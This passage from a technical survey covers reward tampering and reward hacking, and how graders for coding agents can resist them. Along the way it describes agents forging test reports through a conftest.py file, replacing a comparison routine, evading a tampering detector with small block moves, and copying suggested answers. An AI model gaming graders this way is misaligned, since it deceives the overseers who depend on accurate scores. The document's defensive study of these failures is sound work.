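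History-based rewards don't protect the reward function itself, because the original function's penalties no longer apply once the agent has replaced it. The designer still needs isolation or current-reward-function optimization for that.

### Rewarding what the agent believes

Hibbard (2011), in *Model-based Utility Functions*, proposed a different input. The agent first learns a model of its environment, and its utility function then scores the state of that model instead of the raw observations. Hibbard compares this to a dog owner who can neither see nor hear the dogs but believes they are resting in the kitchen. The owner wants the dogs to be well, so a false picture of happy dogs would be no use. If utility depends on a single yes-or-no fact s, then

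```
utility = P(s is true | history)  × (utility if true)
        + P(s is false | history) × (utility if false)
```

An agent that forges a test report for the median function knows the report is fake, so the report doesn't raise the agent's probability that the function works, and the forgery earns no reward.

*Avoiding Wireheading with Value Reinforcement Learning* (2016) shows that an agent's incentive to delude itself depends on its utility function. The agent has no such incentive if its utility depends only on the inner state, but a strong one if its utility is simply the reward it receives.

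Everitt and colleagues write the belief-based reward as R(B_t; Θ^R), where B_t is the agent's summary of what it has learned. Different predictive models can encode the same belief differently. One might write 90% confidence in the first of two states as (0.9, 0.1) and another as (0.1, 0.9). If the encoding changes while the reward function stays the same, the agent starts to pursue the opposite outcome. The agent can plan for such a change or ignore it, as with changes to the reward function:

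- Claim 8: a TI-considering agent may have an instrumental goal to preserve its predictive model.
- Claim 9: a TI-ignoring agent has no instrumental goal to influence its predictive model.

Both claims assume that the reward function is fixed and that the predictive model is private, meaning that the model affects the world only through the agent's actions. Even then, belief-based rewards solve input tampering only if the reward function interprets the beliefs correctly. Otherwise the agent may seek out beliefs that the function misinterprets. The observations must also sometimes reveal whether the task is done, or nothing makes the beliefs track it. Hibbard supports the proposal with two worked examples but no general proof, and notes that the designer must describe the valued objects well enough to find them in a model the agent has not yet learned.

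Coding agents don't have beliefs that a grader can read directly. A grader could prompt the model to report whether its code works, but training can shape that report, as it shaped the self-grades of Africa and Ting's models. A grader could instead try to read the belief from the network's internal activity. But in a language model the same parameters produce both the beliefs and the actions, so every training update could change the encoding that the grader relies on.

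### Asking about one action while taking another

*Avoiding Tampering Incentives in Deep RL via Decoupled Approval* (Uesato, Kumar et al., 2020) leaves the feedback open to corruption but changes which action gets credit for it. At each step, the agent draws two actions independently from its current policy. It carries out the first and asks a supervisor how good the second would be. Training uses the supervisor's answer to adjust the probability of the second action only.

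Suppose an agent chooses equally often between honest work, which the supervisor rates 1, and pressing a button, which the supervisor rates 0. The button adds 10 to whatever feedback arrives next. The average feedback is then

```
                     honest work     pressing the button
ordinary training    1               0 + 10 = 10
decoupled            1 + 5 = 6       0 + 5 = 5
```

In ordinary training, pressing the button raises the feedback for pressing it. Under decoupling, the agent presses the button half the time whichever action it asks about, so the feedback on both actions rises by 5 on average and honest work still scores higher. In the general proof, the corruption likewise adds the same expected amount to the feedback on every query, and adding a constant to all feedback doesn't change the expected policy-gradient update.

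The experiments used REALab, where an agent collected apples and its feedback sat in blocks that it could push around.

| Training method | Episodes with tampering | Average return |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reinforcement learning | 78% | 1.0 |
| Ordinary, with a penalty for detected tampering | 84% | 1.2 |
| Approval without decoupling | 18% | 13.4 |
| Decoupled approval | 6% | 13.7 |
| True rewards that the agent could not corrupt | 6% | 14.8 |

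The last two rows of the table show the same amount of tampering, so decoupled approval removed as much tampering as this measure could show. But most of the improvement came from approval alone, because the agent optimised each action for immediate approval and had no reason to set up later chances to tamper. The penalty failed because the agent learned to move the blocks in small steps that the detector missed.

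The guarantee assumes that approval is accurate and that any corruption adds the same amount to the feedback whatever the query. Uesato and colleagues consider the second assumption too strong for many real settings. It fails for what they call self-aggrandizing actions, which raise the feedback specifically on queries about themselves. A patch with a conftest.py file that forges the test report is an extreme case, because the forgery affects only the report on that patch. Decoupling doesn't help if the grader runs the queried patch. It would help more against lasting damage, such as the replaced comparison routine on AgentBench, which passes every later answer. A supervisor could instead read the patch without running it, but the guarantee would then depend on how well the supervisor reads code.

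*MONA*, which also trains on an overseer's approval one step at a time, includes a coding case in which the agent supplies part of the grader's input. The agent is rewarded first for writing valid and correct tests, but not for making them thorough, and then for writing code that passes them. Ordinary training produced tests that all had the same right answer, so trivial code could pass. The *MONA* agent got a lower measured reward but did much better on separate, high-quality tests. The method removes the incentive for cheats that need several steps, but not for a forging patch, which needs only one.

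### Hidden tests that the grader draws at random

A grader can also limit how often wrong work passes, whatever the agent's motives. Computer scientists use this kind of guarantee in interactive proofs, where a prover tries to convince a verifier that a statement is true. *Formal Verification of the Sumcheck Protocol* (2024) gives the two standard conditions. Completeness means that an honest prover can usually convince the verifier of a true statement. Soundness means that no prover, however dishonest, can usually convince the verifier of a false one, so a grader's soundness guarantee doesn't depend on assumptions about what the agent wants.

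Random testing gives the simplest such bound. Suppose a program returns wrong answers on at least a fraction ε of the inputs in some distribution, and the grader draws n inputs independently from that distribution. Each test misses the fault with probability at most 1 − ε, so

```
P(all n tests pass) ≤ (1 − ε)^n
0.95^100 ≈ 0.006
```

A program that is wrong on 5% of inputs therefore passes 100 tests about 0.6% of the time. The bound has several conditions:

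- The grader draws the inputs after the agent has handed over its submission, so the agent can't prepare a lookup table.
- A trusted program outside the submission's reach compares the returned values with correct answers, which it needs some reliable way to compute.
- Every run starts fresh. Otherwise a program could count its calls, answer the first hundred correctly and fail from then on.

Blum, Luby and Rubinfeld (1989), in *Program Result Checking against Adaptive Programs and in Cryptographic Settings*, studied how to check a program whose answers can depend on earlier questions, a difficulty that fresh runs remove.

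The distribution of test inputs matters as much as the number of tests. If the grader draws only lists of odd length, a median function that fails on every even-length list has an ε of zero and always passes. Rare faults take many tests to find. Keeping the chance of a pass below 1% requires about 4.6/ε tests, which is 90 for ε = 0.05 and about 4,600 for ε = 0.001. The bound also applies only to the program's behavior during grading, so it doesn't cover a submission that takes over the adapter to supply correct values and leaves the library broken for everyone else.

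The chance that a passing program is wrong can be much higher than 0.6%. Suppose 99% of submissions are wrong on 5% of inputs and the other 1% are correct. Then about 37% of the submissions that pass are wrong. In training, a thousand such wrong attempts would earn about six undeserved rewards, and the update would reinforce whatever those six did. Doubling the number of tests to 200 cuts the expected number of undeserved rewards to about 0.04.

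For some functions, a designer can repair the remaining errors. *A Guide to Self-Testing/Correcting Pairs* (Warmbrand, 2003) summarises a method that first tests a program and then uses it to compute answers that are correct with a chosen probability. For example, if a program P should multiply by a fixed constant modulo m, the designer can compute the answer for x as P(x + r) − P(r), where r is random. Each call has a random input, so if P is wrong on 5% of inputs, the result is wrong at most 10% of the time, even for an x on which P always fails. Repeating this with new values of r and taking the most common answer reduces the error further. The method needs an algebraic rule that links the answers on different inputs, which most software lacks.

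### Checking a result without recomputing it

Unlike random tests, which evaluate a program by a sample of its answers, a result checker evaluates the one answer at hand. In the definition that UC Davis' *Lecture 10* attributes to Manuel Blum, a checker must always accept a correct program, and if the program is wrong on the given input, the checker must report the error with very high probability. This holds for every input, so it doesn't matter how rare the fault is.

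The standard example is a test by Rūsiņš Freivalds for matrix multiplication. Sinclair (2003), in *Fingerprints, Polynomials, and Pattern Matching*, introduces it with a situation much like grading: somebody supplies code that is supposed to multiply matrices, and the recipient wants to check it for much less work than multiplying. Given A, B and a claimed product C, the checker

1. picks a random column r of zeros and ones,
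2. computes Cr,
3. computes Br and then A(Br), and
4. accepts if Cr and A(Br) are equal.

Take a product with one wrong entry, 51 where there should be 50:

```
A = [1 2]    B = [5 6]    C = [19 22]
    [3 4]        [7 8]        [43 51]

r = (0, 0):   Cr = (0, 0)      A(Br) = (0, 0)      accept
r = (1, 0):   Cr = (19, 43)    A(Br) = (19, 43)    accept
r = (0, 1):   Cr = (22, 51)    A(Br) = (22, 50)    reject
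r = (1, 1):   Cr = (41, 94)    A(Br) = (41, 93)    reject
```

Two of the four possible columns expose the error, and in general at least half do. If C is wrong, AB − C has a nonzero entry d, say in column j. With the other entries of r fixed, switching the j-th from 0 to 1 changes the entry of (AB − C)r in the same row as d by d, so at most one of the two choices can make that entry zero. Each trial therefore misses the error with probability at most one half, and 20 independent trials all miss it with probability at most 1/2²⁰, less than one in a million.

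*Using randomness in algorithms* (Magniez and L'Hostis, 2014) gives 3n² additions and multiplications per trial for n × n matrices. With n = 1,000, twenty trials need about 60 million multiplications, compared with a billion for multiplying the matrices by the school method. The check requires neither the right answer nor access to the code. The grader has to choose r after C is fixed, because anyone who knows r in advance can construct a wrong C that passes. The bound also assumes exact arithmetic. Routines for graphics processors usually round, so their graders have to allow small differences, and a wrong result within that tolerance will pass.

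*Hints and Principles for Computer System Design* (2020) describes how to check the output of a sorting program. One check confirms that the output is in order and has the same length as the input, but a list of zeros of the right length would pass. A further check computes a hash (a short number derived from the data) for each item, combines the hashes in a way that doesn't depend on the items' order, and compares the results before and after sorting. The paper also describes translation validation, which checks each compiled program against its source code instead of proving the compiler correct.

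### Proofs that cover every input

A formal proof can show that code meets its specification on every input, including inputs too rare for random tests to find. *The Prover Is the Judge* (2026) uses machine-checked proof as the strongest of four checks on security software written by agents. The others are comparisons with known answers for specific inputs, trials with independent implementations, and specially built checks for properties such as running time that doesn't depend on secret data. The paper keeps these weaker checks because a proof covers only what the specification mentions.

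A proof checker has to use its own settings, but the checker in the Lean case on Terminal-Bench 3 did not. A safe grader supplies the theorem's statement, the permitted assumptions and the checker's configuration, and accepts only the proof from the agent.

The checker can also be faulty. In *Zero-Trust Formal Methods* (2026), AI agents built formally verified programs to check the answers of untrusted solvers. One validator reported full success although its rules allowed a false proof. One verified checker could still print the wrong verdict because the code that produced its output was faulty. A comparison passed because wrong file names left it with no files to compare. Independent review and further testing found the first two faults, and the agent assembling the system reported the third. The data couldn't distinguish honest mistakes from gaming, but a sound check has to reject both.

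Once the checker is sound, the specification matters most, and *Zero-Trust Formal Methods* concludes that no tool can check whether the specification is adequate. Suppose the specification of the median function requires that at least half of the list be no larger than the result and at least half no smaller. For the list [4, 1, 3, 2], the value 2 meets this plausible requirement, but the user wanted 2.5. An agent could prove that its function meets the specification on every non-empty list even though the function returns the lower of the two middle values whenever the list has an even length.

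### When optimising a stated goal cannot hurt the intended one

A specification, a test suite and a checker are all proxies for the task the designer has in mind. Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, ask when an agent can optimise a proxy without any risk to the true goal. Let J be the expected total reward of a policy. The proxy is *hackable* if there are two available policies π and π′ with

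```
J_proxy(π) < J_proxy(π′)   and   J_true(π) > J_true(π′)
```

In their example, a robot can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, and each clean room is worth 1 to the owner. A proxy that rewards cleaning the attic and the bedroom is unhackable, because no choice of rooms scores higher on the proxy and lower on the true reward than another choice. A proxy that rewards cleaning only the attic is hackable, because cleaning just the attic scores higher on the proxy than cleaning the other two rooms, but lower on the true reward.

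The answer changes when policies can be random. Suppose a grader pays for the fraction of tests passed:

| Submission | Score | True value |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing works | 0 | 0 |
| Half the tests pass | 0.5 | 0.2 |
| Everything works | 1 | 1 |

The score and the true value rank the three submissions identically. But an agent that always submits the middle one has an average score of 0.5 and an average value of 0.2, while an agent that fully succeeds 40% of the time and otherwise delivers nothing averages 0.4 on both. The first agent therefore gets the higher average score, even though the user prefers the second.

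Skalse and colleagues prove that this is typical. If a set of policies contains an open region, roughly meaning that the action probabilities can shift slightly in any direction, the only unhackable proxies are constant or rank all policies exactly as the true reward does. This also applies to the set of nearly optimal policies, because it contains an open region. But for a finite set of policies, at least two of which behave differently, there is always an unhackable proxy that is neither constant nor equivalent to the true reward. The theorems assume finitely many states and actions, and rewards that depend only on the current state and action.

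For a pass-or-fail grader, a single wrong submission that passes makes the proxy hackable. An agent that always submits it scores 1 and does no tasks, while an agent that does half its tasks honestly and fails the rest scores 0.5. The definition is strict, however, because it applies even when the proxy misranks two agents by too little to matter. Skalse and colleagues also stress that a hackable proxy won't necessarily lead to hacking.

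They suggest a looser definition that ignores small losses, and random tests can come close to meeting it. Suppose good work always passes, other work passes with probability at most δ, and g is the share of good work. The average score s is then at most g + δ(1 − g), which gives

```
g ≥ (s − δ) / (1 − δ)
```

If the grader runs 100 random tests and "good" work is wrong on less than 5% of inputs, then δ, the chance that bad work passes, is about 0.006. An average score of 0.90 then guarantees that at least 89.9% of the work is good, whether or not the agent tried to cheat. If a forged report always passes, δ is 1 and the score guarantees nothing about how much of the work is good.

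A designer can't learn δ from the scores alone. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (Moya, Thornley and Lin, 2026) analyses training with a fixed grader that accepts all correct responses and possibly some wrong ones. It proves that the complete record of prompts, responses and scores has the same distribution whether or not any accepted response is wrong. No monitor that uses only this record can detect the errors, and no correction based on it can guarantee fewer errors without losing correct responses. Suppose acceptance rises from 50% to 80% while the wrong share of accepted responses rises from 10% to 50%. The score improves, but correct responses fall from 45% to 40% of all responses, and only independent audits of correctness would reveal the decline.

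The audits can be sparse if training uses them well. In *Decision-Observable Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a small model trained on arithmetic with a learned proxy reward reached a proxy score of 0.959 while its accuracy fell from a peak of 0.818 to 0.318. It had learned to copy a suggested answer that was right about 30% of the time. Replacing 5% of the proxy's scores with verified results left accuracy at 0.320. Using the same share of verified results to correct the proxy's errors prevented the collapse, although building the proxy had already taken 4,096 verified labels.

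### Coding tasks with and without checkable answers

How much of this a designer can use depends on the task.

| Task | What a grader can check | What stays open |
|---|---|---|
| Sorting, matrix products, timetables with fixed rules | Each result | Results that nobody checks |
| A function with a trusted reference version | Values on random hidden inputs | Rare inputs |
| A compiler | Each compiled program against its source | Speed of the compiled program |
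| A mathematical proof | Every step | Whether the theorem is the intended one |
| A bug fix in a large project | The reported behaviour | Damage elsewhere in the project |

A grader can't judge speed from the answer alone, since fast and slow programs can return the same values. It can instead use a clock outside the submission's environment, starting it when it sends an unpredictable input and stopping it when a correct answer comes back. The submission can't make this time look shorter than it was. But the measurement includes start-up and data transfer, which can hide the improvement the task asked for.

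A running service conflicts with the requirement for fresh runs, because its behaviour is supposed to depend on earlier requests. The grader can treat a random sequence of requests as one input and restart the service before each sequence. The bound then applies only to sequences of the length tested, so it does not rule out a fault that appears after the service has run for a week.

There is no agreed property that a grader can certify as maintainability. Maintainability depends on what later programmers will need to change and how easily they can understand the code. A grader could keep some change requests secret and measure how much work another programmer needs to carry them out, but this is slow and covers only the changes that the designer thought of. Without such a test, the grader has to rely on a reviewer's judgment.
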